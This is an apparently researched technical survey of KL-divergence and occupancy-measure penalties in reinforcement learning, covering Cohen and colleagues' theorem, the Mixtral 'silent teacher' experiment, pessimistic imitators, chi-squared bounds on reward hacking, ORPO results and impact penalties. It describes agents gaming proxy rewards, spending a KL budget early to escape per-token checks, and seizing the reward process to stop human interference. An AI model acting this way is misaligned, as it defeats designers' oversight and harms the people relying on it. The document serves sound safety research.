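If the designers sampled from this predictor, they would get the permanently silent teacher about once in a thousand runs. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that advanced systems that only imitate would likely not cause human extinction. Reinforcement learning changes the odds because it searches for whichever hypothesis yields the most reward. With β at 0.1, the switch to silence incurs a one-off penalty of 0.69 points of reward. If each silence yields 0.01 points more than an answer, the extra reward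 offsets the penalty after 69 messages.

All this depends on the predictor treating the agent's own actions as evidence about the person. Ordinary language models do this because they condition on all the earlier text, whoever wrote it. Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, proposes a predictor that treats actions as interventions and updates its beliefs only on how the world responds. With this predictor as the KL reference, the penalty for each silence would in principle stay at about 2.3 nats, as long as the replies to the teacher didn't favour the silent hypothesis.

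### Simple behaviour after an unprecedented event

The mixture bound matters only if harmful behaviour has a reasonable weight. Cohen and colleagues' Theorem 1 shows that it can for Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that considers every computer program that could have produced the data. Each program gets a prior weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is its length in bits, so behaviour with a short description keeps a relatively high weight until the data contradict it.

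Take any program that predicts the trusted person, and pick an event $E$ that has never happened. Now write a second program that behaves identically until $E$ happens and from then on searches for actions with a high reward. The two programs have made the same predictions about everything so far, so no existing data can favour one over the other. The second is longer by at most

$$\Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(c) + d$$

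bits. Here $K$ is the length of the shortest program that computes the thing in brackets, $U$ is the reward function, and $c$ is a number that tells the search when to stop. The constant $d$ covers the code for the search itself. Every program has a counterpart like this, so together the counterparts hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight. By the mixture bound, switching to high-reward behaviour after $E$ costs at most $\Delta \ln 2$ nats. (The published theorem divides by the logarithm of 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser bound that also holds.)

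The number $c$ equals the target reward multiplied by the probability that the predictor gave to the whole history, and writing it out exactly could take many bits. The proof works for any target reward below the maximum, including one that makes $c$ short to write, though this choice may lower the reward.

An agent that is willing to wait can also save its KL budget. The divergence over a lifetime is the expected sum of the divergences at each step, so an agent that copies the reference until $E$ happens uses none of the budget before then.

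The theorem shows that a policy with nearly maximal reward can incur only a small KL penalty. Cohen and colleagues conclude that such a policy is dangerous by also assuming that the reward is imperfect, that the surest way to maximise it may be to take control of the reward process and stop people from interfering, and that the agent is capable enough to find such a strategy. The theorem would not be worrying if a harmless policy earned the maximum reward.

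The size of Δ matters too. If the extra code took 1,000 bits, the bound would be 693 nats, and a limit of 20 nats per conversation might well prevent the switch. But spread over a million tokens of work, 693 nats is only 0.0007 nats per token.

### Why more data helps so slowly

The amount of data does not appear in the bound, so a larger dataset does not in itself solve the problem, even though it gives the predictor more information about the person. More data help only because more of the simple events will already have happened, so any event that is still unprecedented takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this by asking readers to compare the simplest unprecedented event of the past month with the simplest one from their second month of life.

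Their Proposition 2 states that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm of the amount of data and the logarithm of that logarithm. The proof uses events of the form "the history has reached step $T$". Some enormous values of $T$, such as 10 to the power of 10 billion, have very short descriptions, and there is always another such value that the history has not yet reached.

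This proof has a practical weakness, because the agent may never reach step $T$. A more modest argument works within a normal lifetime. After a trillion steps, an agent could identify the next step by its number, which takes about 40 bits plus a few more to mark where the number ends. That adds roughly 28 nats to the KL penalty for switching, and ten times as much data would add only 2.3 more. Cohen and colleagues also note that developers of self-driving cars have huge datasets and still constantly find unprecedented road conditions.

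In one respect ordinary training is less protective than the theorem assumes. Cohen and colleagues measure the divergence under the worst observations the agent could receive, while training runs average it over the training prompts. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) shows what this average can miss. If training changes a model's weights by a small vector $v$, the average divergence is approximately

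$$\tfrac{1}{2} \, v^\top F \, v$$

where the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the model's responses are to each weight, on the training prompts only. A change that barely affects those responses can have a large effect on others. The paper concludes that small divergences in its training logs put no limit on how much the rate of unsafe answers changed in plain chat.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

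Cohen and colleagues tested part of their argument using Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model trained only to predict text, as the reference. An agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. A small classifier scored each of the student's replies from 0 to 1 for positive sentiment, and the agent's reward was the sum of these scores over an episode of 256 tokens.

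The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per token. Once the agent had found a good enough strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty high enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. They therefore gave the agent a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per episode and designed its network to stay within it. At each token, the network set how much of the remaining budget to use. They trained three agents with 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it earned much less reward than the others.

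The agents drifted towards silence. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and blank exchanges are short, so many of them fit into an episode. With a KL limit of 20 nats, the agent could diverge enough at the start to say nothing from then on. It also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted in even more replies. With 10 nats, it couldn't change the spacing or reliably keep the student quiet, but it still used nearly the whole limit moving towards silence. In both cases, most of the KL divergence came in the first few replies, as the mixture bound would predict.

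The researchers then doubled the episode length to 512 tokens and kept the total KL budget the same, which halved the divergence per token. If the per-token figure determined how unusual the behaviour looked, empty replies should have become rarer. Instead, their share stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20. The agent uses up divergence to switch behaviour only once, and a longer episode leaves more room after the switch. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence.

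GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts from the reference and the two kinds of agent. It usually preferred the one with less optimisation:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Reference against 20-nat agent | Reference, 88.7% | Reference, 96.0% |
| Reference against 10-nat agent | Reference, 84.7% | Reference, 71.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

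A developer who saw a total KL divergence of 10 or 20 would have little reason to suspect that a teacher had stopped talking. On a different task, *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* reports a final divergence of 11.6 for a policy trained with a KL penalty and 114 for one trained without it.

Cohen and colleagues also argue that the agent had moved further from real human behaviour than from Mixtral. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and they doubt that even one in 22,000 teachers in the training data would keep responding to a student's remarks with silence. This is a judgement about the data, and they give no count to support it.

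The experiment left one step of the theory untested. Theorem 1 relies on high-reward behaviour being simple because a short program can search for it. Silence is simple, and probably optimal for this reward, but its simplicity doesn't depend on the reward it earns. The experiment does support the other steps. The predictor assigned some probability to a simple behaviour that people would rarely show, and the agent found that behaviour and made it routine while incurring only a small total KL penalty. The outcome was unhelpful rather than dangerous, and no unprecedented event triggered it.

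### Objections to the idealised predictor

No one can run Solomonoff induction, and Cohen and colleagues call their reliance on it the main limitation of their negative results. A neural network does not keep a weight for every possible program, so it may give the harmful counterparts far less probability than they have in the theorem, or more. Cohen and colleagues reply that Solomonoff induction formalises extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure should worry anyone building predictors that come closer to it. They also cite an argument by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that neural networks generalise well because they approximate Solomonoff induction's bias towards short programs. The Mixtral experiment is better evidence, because it showed the predicted weakness in a network that nobody had designed to be Bayesian.

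Another possible response is to replace KL divergence with a different measure. Total variation distance, which adds up the absolute differences in probability, would be worse. Under a limit of 0.01, an agent could, about one time in a hundred, do something the reference never does. Cohen and colleagues prove that with this measure the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the reward, even if the reference is the trusted person. Capping the ratio of the agent's probabilities to the reference's works better. If the reference gives permanent silence a weight of 1/1000, a tenfold cap on whole sequences limits such silence to about one run in a hundred, though the person would never have chosen it.

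In a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader compared the result to adversarial images, where a tiny change makes a classifier fail. The reader suggested checking whether behaviour looks normal at several scales, from single tokens to a summary of the whole conversation. This might well catch the silent teacher, because "the teacher never answered" is an odd summary of a lesson, even though each blank line late in the episode is highly probable given the blanks before it. The reader noted that someone would have to test whether odd summaries get low probabilities.

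### A reference that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL penalty and changing the predictor. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, had already designed an imitator that deliberately underestimates the probability of every action. It works in three steps:

1. Rank the hypotheses about the person by their current weight. Keep each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it.
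2. Give each action the lowest probability that any of the remaining hypotheses gives it.
3. These probabilities usually add up to less than one. Use what is left over as the probability of asking the person to choose.

Suppose two hypotheses about the teacher remain. Under one, the teacher answers 90 percent of the time and stays silent 10 percent of the time. Under the other, the teacher answers 99.9 percent of the time and stays silent 0.1 percent of the time. The imitator answers 90 percent of the time, stays silent 0.1 percent of the time, and asks for help the remaining 9.9 percent. Averaging the two hypotheses would make silence about fifty times as likely.

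As long as the person's true policy τ is among the remaining hypotheses, the imitator $\nu_\alpha$ never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. It follows that

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \nu_\alpha) \ge D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$$

so any limit on the divergence from the imitator is at least as strict as the same limit on the divergence from the person. If the person would never delete the records, a policy with a finite divergence from the imitator never will either. The true policy remains in the set forever with a probability of at least $1 - \alpha/w$, where $w$ is its prior weight. Cohen and colleagues summarise the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

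However, the agent sometimes has to stop and ask for help. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking is finite, so requests become rarer over time. They also ran a toy example in which an imitator considered about half a million hypotheses to learn how a travel agent chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. Over 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times, or for roughly 4 percent of the recommendations, and no client left in any of the 20 runs.

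The proven bound is far weaker than this result. With equal prior weights and the example's α of $10^{-14}$, the bound on the sum of cubes is about $2 \times 10^{50}$. It grows with the cube of $1/\alpha$ and with $1/w$, and α must be smaller than $w$. For a realistic set of hypotheses about a person, $w$ would be very small.

Readers debated this dependence in 2021 in response to *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a forum post announcing the imitator. One described a case with $N$ hypotheses, all but one of them wrong, in which each decision divides them in a way that might hide a catastrophe, so the imitator would have to ask about all $N$ decisions. Cohen agreed that the worst case is at least that bad but thought it unrealistic, since most wrong hypotheses would soon mispredict something ordinary and lose their weight. Another reader sketched a scheme for simple deterministic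 cases. Under this scheme, the number of questions depends mainly on the ratio of ε, the total weight of malicious hypotheses, to δ, a lower limit on the weight of the true one. The first reader replied that this ratio might be $2^{100}$ or more.

The guarantee also requires the true policy to be among the hypotheses from the start, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede is often infeasible for people. As of 2024, nobody had a practical way to compute the imitator. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate the set of plausible hypotheses, but where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to rely on one without a strong argument that it covers every important possibility.

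Even a perfect version of this method would limit what an agent can achieve. In the LessWrong discussion, one reader objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. Another pointed out that people can recognise a good result, such as a cure for malaria, even if it took steps they would never have thought of. Cohen and colleagues accept some of this limitation. They aim for "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman" performance and don't claim that their method can achieve the best possible performance.

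### More practical relatives

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives a method that developers can run today. It uses $k$ separate models, of which at least $s$ are assumed to be safe, though nobody needs to know which. The algorithm draws a candidate response from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average of all $k$. After $R$ rejections it declines to answer. The chance of an unsafe response is at most $R$ times the average chance for the $s$ safest models. In a small test with three image generators, one of which was compromised, the method returned none of the compromised generator's images across 30 prompts. It declined to answer 37 percent of the time with one attempt and never with four.

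Like the pessimistic imitator, this method favours responses that several models find plausible. It has trouble with long texts, because the wordings that two safe models find likely may barely overlap. Kalai and colleagues warn that the overlap can shrink exponentially with length, in which case the algorithm nearly always declines. The method also might not have prevented the silent teacher. If all the models had learned from similar text, they might all give silence a similar probability, so their agreement would not protect against it.

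Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, avoid using a set of hypotheses. Their agent asks a mentor for help when a situation is too unlike those it has already met. They prove that the agent's average shortfall in reward relative to the mentor and its rate of asking both fall towards zero, even where some mistakes are irreversible. The proof needs a reliable measure of how similar two situations are, and the guarantee weakens quickly as situations become more complex. If describing a situation takes $n$ numbers, the total shortfall can grow as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ over $T$ steps. With ten numbers and a million steps, that is about 534,000 before any constants, so the bound on the average shortfall has only roughly halved since the first step.

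Ensembles of policies now need less memory and computation. *POETS* (2026) describes one that needs about as much of both as ordinary training with GRPO. But it is designed to explore when the reward is uncertain, so it picks one member at random and follows it. A pessimistic reference would have to take the lowest probability across all the members, and we would still need some assurance that at least one of them had ruled out the harmful act.

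## Comparing action probabilities when the harm lies in the states reached

Even a reference policy that ruled out every harmful act would not prevent all harm, because an agent can do harm through actions that are each ordinary for the reference. Suppose an agent drives a delivery van for 1,000 steps. At the first junction, the reference policy turns onto a mountain road 1 percent of the time. The new policy always takes that turn, then drives exactly as the reference would on that road. The KL divergence for the whole trip is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, all from the first step. That averages only 0.0046 nats per step, yet the van spends the rest of the trip in places the reference seldom visits. If the road is icy, being there is dangerous even when the agent drives normally.

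A second van keeps to the usual route but checks its left camera first 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the reference. This adds 0.005 nats at every step, or 5.0 nats in total. A KL penalty on actions therefore penalizes this harmless habit slightly more than the mountain road. Cohen and colleagues advise watching the total instead of the average, but that doesn't distinguish the two vans.

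### Occupancy measures

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose comparing where policies end up. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of its time that it spends taking each action in each state:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s, \, a_t = a)$$

The discount factor γ, a number just below one, gives later steps less weight, and the factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one. There is also a version that counts states alone. If every step of the trip counts equally, the vans compare as follows (the last row uses a divergence defined below):

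| | Mountain road | Camera habit |
|---|---|---|
| KL between actions, average per step | 0.0046 | 0.0050 |
| KL between actions, total | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| KL between occupancy measures | 4.6 | 0.0050 |
| Chi-squared between occupancy measures | 99 | 0.01 |

The KL divergence between two policies' occupancy measures can't exceed the total KL divergence between their action distributions, provided both discount time in the same way, because a single moment of a trajectory carries no more information about which policy produced it than the whole trajectory does. The occupancy divergence can be far smaller when the differences in action have little effect on which states are reached.

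Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that penalising the average divergence between actions can't guarantee that a policy serves its designers at least as well as the reference. This holds for KL, for chi-squared and for a wide family of similar measures, however the designers scale the penalty. The proof uses a small world with a good state that the proxy reward scores as bad, and a bad state that it scores as good. Once the agent moves from the good state to the bad one, it cannot return. (Two further states, where proxy and true utility agree, keep the proxy reasonable overall.)

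Suppose the reference policy leaves the good state with a probability of 0.001 per step and the new policy does so with a probability of 0.002. If γ is 0.999 and the correlation between proxy and true utility is 0.5, the share of time in the bad state rises from 12.5 to 16.7 percent. The proxy reward rises by 0.083 and true utility falls by the same amount. The average KL divergence between the policies' action distributions is only about 0.00003 nats, so β would have to be around 2,600 to cancel the gain in proxy reward. The KL divergence between their occupancy measures is 0.014 nats, more than 400 times as large.

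When a language model writes a single response, the two KL divergences are equal, because the state is the text so far and only one sequence of tokens leads to it. Laidlaw and colleagues expected them to differ once developers trained language models to use tools or hold long conversations, since a web page or another person can then change what happens next. Even within a model's own text, a KL penalty can constrain some parts more than others. In June 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that the penalty can keep written reasoning near the reference while actions change.

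### Correlated proxies and the bound on true utility

Stating when an occupancy penalty works requires a definition of an acceptable proxy reward. A reward that is the opposite of true utility would lead to terrible behaviour, but nobody would call it a proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues require the proxy $U$ and the true utility $V$ to have a positive correlation ρ across the states and actions that the reference policy visits. In ordinary traffic, for example, higher average speeds go with shorter journeys, so speed is a correlated proxy for journey time. They define reward hacking as training on such a proxy and ending up with less true utility than the reference policy.

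Their measure of distance is the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)} - 1$$

It has a convenient property, which follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If some quantity has a standard deviation of 1 under the reference, moving to the new policy can change its average by at most the square root of χ². Now rescale $U$ and $V$ so that each has a standard deviation of 1. The part of the proxy that true utility does not account for, $U - \rho V$, has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. At most $\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\chi^2}$ of any gain in the proxy can come from that part, and the rest must come from true utility. In the original units, with $J$ for a policy's average and σ for the standard deviation under the reference,

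$$\frac{J_V(\pi) - J_V(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sigma_V} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{J_U(\pi) - J_U(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sigma_U} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}})}\right)$$

The bound applies only if the new policy never does anything the reference policy never does. The bound suggests maximising the proxy reward minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, with $\lambda = \sigma_U\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$.

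The weaker the proxy's correlation, the more the proxy must rise before the bound guarantees any improvement. With a correlation of 0.5 and a χ² of 1, it must rise by more than 0.87 standard deviations, and no policy at that distance can raise it by more than 1. With a correlation of 0.9, a rise of 0.44 is enough. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct cases where some policy is better than the reference by both measures but the bound is not above zero for any policy, so a designer who trusted only the bound would stay with the reference.

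Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, work out the worst true utility that is consistent with a given correlation and train against it. Writing $g$ for the proxy's gain in standard deviations, they replace the right-hand side above with

$$\rho g - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}$$

This bound is tighter, but both bounds become positive at the same gain, $\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\chi^2}$. The new one therefore guarantees larger improvements without certifying any additional policy as better than the reference.

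### What chi-squared changes for rare events

The penalty on an action grows with the logarithm of its probability ratio under KL, but with the ratio itself under chi-squared (χ²). In the earlier hospital example, χ² is about 1.0 for the policy that deletes patient records a thousand times as often and about 1.8 for the policy that uses the phrase "In summary" more often. The harmless change still scores higher, but by less than 2 to 1, compared with 86 to 1 under KL. If the deletion rate doubled to one in 500, that policy's χ² would rise to 4.0, above the other policy's, while its KL divergence would still be only 0.013 nats.

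In reply to the proposal, Kwa and colleagues argue that KL divergence has an inherent weakness that remains when designers apply it to occupancy measures. They are right about KL, because a policy that very rarely visits a disastrous state can still incur almost no KL penalty.

Their objection is much weaker against χ². In their construction with a power-law tail of $1/t^2$, χ² stays at about 100 however high the threshold. If rewards have finite variance under the reference, a small χ² allows only a small gain in average reward. But χ² fails for heavier tails. With a tail of $1/t^{1.5}$, the variance is infinite, and the same construction has a χ² of only 0.03 at a threshold of ten million.

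### Estimating the divergence with a discriminator

A designer can compute action probabilities directly from the two models, but nobody can list how often a policy visits every state of a realistic environment. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratio with a discriminator, a second neural network that learns to tell which policy produced a given state and action. If it is trained perfectly, its output is

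$$d(s,a) = \ln \frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}$$

The ORPO algorithm collects episodes from both policies, trains the discriminator on them, and estimates χ² as the new policy's average of $e^d - 1$. It then subtracts $\lambda e^d / \sqrt{\chi^2}$ from the proxy reward, updates the policy, and repeats. States that the new policy visits much more often than the reference does therefore receive a large penalty.

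Because $e^d$ can be enormous, the researchers capped the penalty for any one state and action, and dropped the highest and lowest 1 percent of values when estimating χ². Training crashed without the cap. Raising or lowering the cap tenfold made little difference to the results, but capping and trimming both discount the rare, extreme ratios that are the reason to use χ². A designer who used the trimmed estimate as a warning signal would completely miss the deletion of patient records, because deletions make up only 0.1 percent of what the policy does.

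In the blood glucose simulator described below, Laidlaw and colleagues found that the discriminator's output matched the exact log ratio well. Liu and colleagues, however, found that ORPO gave the discriminator too few updates, so policies still visited states that the reference did not cover. More training considerably reduced these visits. In two environments the discriminator flagged no such states, and Liu and colleagues could not tell whether there were none or it had missed rare ones.

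They also prove an upper bound on the discriminator's error that shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data. But the bound applies to the average error over the states the reference visits, so a huge error on a state it visits once in a million steps barely changes that average.

### Results in four tasks

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in three simulators and on a language model:

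- In traffic control, an agent drives some of the cars where a slip road joins a motorway. The proxy is average speed and the true utility is a short average journey. Without a penalty, the agent's car stops on the slip road for good, so that traffic on the motorway never has to slow down.
- In pandemic policy, an agent sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political cost.
- In blood glucose control, an agent gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. True utility measures the patient's health, but the proxy gives priority to saving money on insulin.
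- The language model, Pythia-1.4B, trained on scores from a small reward model. A much larger reward model stood in for true utility.

The references in the simulators imitated a standard model of human driving, a mixture of real and invented government strategies, and an established insulin controller. For the language model, the reference was the same model before reinforcement learning. The table gives the median true utility over five runs, with each method at its best penalty weight, and higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

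| Method | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL, states | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – |
| Chi-squared, states | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – |
| KL, states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – |
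| Chi-squared, states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – |
| Trained on true utility | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – |

Glucose control gives the clearest support for occupancy measures. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time barely changes its actions, but the patient's glucose can drift far outside the healthy range. Penalties on actions never beat the reference policy here. The chi-squared penalty on states and actions closed 86 percent of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on true utility, and the KL version closed 81 percent. Most of the benefit therefore came from comparing states rather than from changing the divergence.

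Results in the other simulators are less one-sided. In traffic, an ordinary KL penalty on actions closed 70 percent of the gap, and a chi-squared penalty on states alone did much worse. In the pandemic simulator, the best method was a KL penalty on states, which closed only about a fifth of the gap.

The language model experiment tests only the choice of divergence, since comparing action probabilities is equivalent to comparing occupancy there. Chi-squared did slightly better than KL and was more consistent. GPT-4o-mini chose the chi-squared policies' responses over the reference policy's between 52 and 54 percent of the time in all five runs. For the KL policies, the range was much wider, from 12 to 54 percent, because one run ended in reward hacking.

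Choosing the weight is harder than it appears from the table. In the traffic environment, halving the weight on the KL penalty for states and actions, from 0.0001 to 0.00005, changed the result from −1.25 to −53.39. Laidlaw and colleagues picked the best weights by looking at true utility, which designers normally can't observe, as Liu and colleagues point out.

Choosing a high weight was not always safe either. In the glucose simulator, the highest weight tested for the chi-squared divergence on states and actions equalled the proxy's standard deviation. That is at least as strict as the theorem requires for any positive correlation, so an exact optimum at that weight could not be worse than the reference. However, the trained policies scored −113.3, well below the reference's −72.6. The theorem assumes that both the optimum and the divergence are exact, and a large weight probably also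 magnifies the discriminator's errors.

### How much depends on the reference

The definition uses the same reference policy to decide whether the proxy is acceptable and how bad a result must be to count as reward hacking. If the reference policy is harmful, a policy that does slightly less harm is not counted as reward hacking. In the pandemic simulator, any policy scoring above −12.26 avoids the label, although a policy trained on true utility reached −2.65. If the reference policy is cautious but visits few situations, the proxy can correlate well with true utility in those situations and be useless elsewhere. Liu and colleagues note that the definition does not constrain the proxy in states the reference policy never visits.

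Rare disasters make the correlation hard to measure. Suppose the proxy matches true utility exactly, except that it scores deleting patient records as average when the true utility is 100 standard deviations below average. If the reference deletes records once in a million steps, the correlation is 0.995. The bound works well in this case. A policy that deletes records once in a thousand steps loses about 0.1 standard deviations of true utility, and the penalty is also about 0.1. But a designer who estimated the correlation from 30,000 steps would most likely see no deletions, conclude that the correlation was 1, and set the penalty to zero.

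The reference also determines whether any weight can work. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested this in four small grid worlds. For each they took a safe reference, a policy that hacks the proxy, and a good policy trained on true utility. They then asked whether any weight on an occupancy penalty would rank the good policy first. Writing $G$ for a policy's gain in proxy reward over the reference and $D$ for its divergence, the weight must satisfy

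$$\frac{G_{\text{hack}} - G_{\text{good}}}{D_{\text{hack}} - D_{\text{good}}} < \lambda < \frac{G_{\text{good}}}{D_{\text{good}}}$$

when the hacking policy is further from the reference. For example, let the good policy gain 2 points at a divergence of 1, and the hacking policy 6 points at a divergence of 2. The weight would have to be above 4 and below 2. If the hacking policy were at a divergence of 4 instead, any weight between 1.33 and 2 would do.

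When the policies chose each action with probability proportional to an exponential of its estimated value, a suitable weight existed in all ten runs of one grid world and in none of the runs of the other three. When they almost always took the action with the highest estimated value, the square root of chi-squared had a suitable weight in 60, 40, 30 and 0 percent of runs across the four grid worlds, and KL had one in 40, 50, 0 and 0 percent. Opryshko and colleagues were promoting a rival method, which screens each new experience before the agent learns from it. They also ranked finished policies without training any under the penalty.

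Still, their result helps explain an apparent success. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried a grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes and can fool the proxy by standing in a sprinkler. A chi-squared penalty on states and actions raised true utility there from 5.86 to 9.17. But they had made the reference policy by training a policy on true utility and adding 10 percent random actions, so a very good policy was close to the reference.

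Occupancy measures also leave out the order of events. Suppose a patient's glucose is dangerously low 1 percent of the time. That could mean 14 minutes a day or a single stretch of more than three and a half days in a year. If the state records only the current glucose level, both patterns can have the same occupancy measure, and any divergence between them is zero. A designer can add recent history to the state, but that creates many more states to compare and leaves the discriminator with fewer examples of each.

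## Impact penalties that compare the world with one where the agent did nothing

Every comparison so far has needed a reference policy that already behaves more or less acceptably, and there may not be one for a new task. An impact penalty instead compares the world with the state it would be in if the agent had done nothing, which requires no example of good behaviour.

Designers use impact penalties to prevent side effects. Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who helped develop several of these penalties, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that a side effect is an impact the agent's objective doesn't require. In the standard example, an agent crossing a room breaks a vase it could have walked around. The reward covers only crossing the room, and no designer can list everything else the agent should leave alone. *Test cases for impact regularisation methods* traces this example to *Concrete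 Problems in AI Safety* (2016).

Designers therefore subtract a general charge for changing things. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give a formula that covers most proposals:

$$R(s_t) = R_{\text{spec}}(s_t) - \lambda \, d(s_t, s'_t)$$

Here $R_{\text{spec}}$ is the reward the designers specified, $s_t$ is the actual state at time $t$, $s'_t$ is the reference state, $d$ is the distance between them, and λ is the penalty per unit of distance. With the inaction baseline, $s'_t$ is the state the world would have reached by time $t$ if the agent had done nothing since the start. The rationale is that people have already arranged most surroundings to suit themselves, so a large change is more likely to do harm than good. An agent can still break eggs to make an omelette, because the reward for the omelette outweighs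 the penalty, but it has little reason to break the vase just to save a few steps.

### From billions of variables to lost options

The idea of comparing the world with one where the AI is inactive goes back to Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. Their reference is a world in which nobody ever successfully turned the AI on. To give that event a definite probability, they imagine that the start signal passes through an unstable gas with a tiny chance of blocking it. They describe each possible future by the values of millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If $v$ is one combination of values, the penalty is

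$$\max_v \big| P(v \mid \text{on}) - P(v \mid \text{off}) \big|$$

One proposed penalty compares worlds where the AI is on with worlds where it is off, using a selected set of variables, in the hope that no AI could gain much power without disturbing some of them. The penalty can't use the KL divergence between the full distributions over worlds, which would be infinite because the AI is on in every world of one distribution and off in every world of the other.

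Taking the maximum can hide a large change. Suppose that with the AI off, the future is equally likely to be any of a million combinations, and with the AI on, any of a million different ones. The penalty is only 0.000001, even though no future is possible in both cases. The formula gives a high penalty to an AI that steers the world into one particular future, which is what Armstrong and Levinstein expected a dangerous AI to do, but a low one to an AI that causes damage whose details remain unpredictable. They suggest that softer versions of the maximum could also work. A sum of the differences would take its highest possible value in this example.

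Armstrong and Levinstein ran no experiments. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a distance that a program can compute in a small simulated world. It measures how many options the agent has removed. Let $\rho(x; y)$ be the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$, which is $\gamma^n$ if the quickest route takes $n$ steps and zero if there is no route. With γ at 0.99, a state 50 steps away has a reachability of 0.61. Relative reachability is the average loss over all states in the set $S$:

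$$d_{\text{RR}}(s_t, s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(\rho(s'_t; s) - \rho(s_t; s), \, 0\big)$$

They tested the relative reachability penalty in a gridworld, a simulated floor of squares, where a box blocks the way to the goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box into a corner and can't get it out. On a slightly longer route, it pushes the box sideways, where it can still move it. An earlier kind of penalty, which measures only how hard it is to return to the reference state, failed to distinguish the two routes. Both got the maximum penalty because the agent ends up on the far side of the box either way and can never restore the original arrangement. The relative reachability penalty is higher for the corner route, because every state with the box elsewhere becomes unreachable, so the agent took the longer route.

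Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced reachable states with achievable goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions besides its main one. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most reward of type $i$ that the agent could still collect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The charge is λ times

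$$\frac{\sum_i \big| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

This version compares the action with doing nothing for one step (the stepwise inaction baseline), but designers can apply the same measure to any reference state. In a similar gridworld with a crate, the agent reached its goal without wedging the crate in the corner. The researchers normally gave the agent 30 randomly generated auxiliary rewards, but found that five were enough. The scaling also makes λ easy to interpret in these tests. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so every auxiliary value drops to zero and the fraction equals 1. This reduces the agent's reward from 1 to 1 − λ, so if λ is above 1, the agent never finishes the task.

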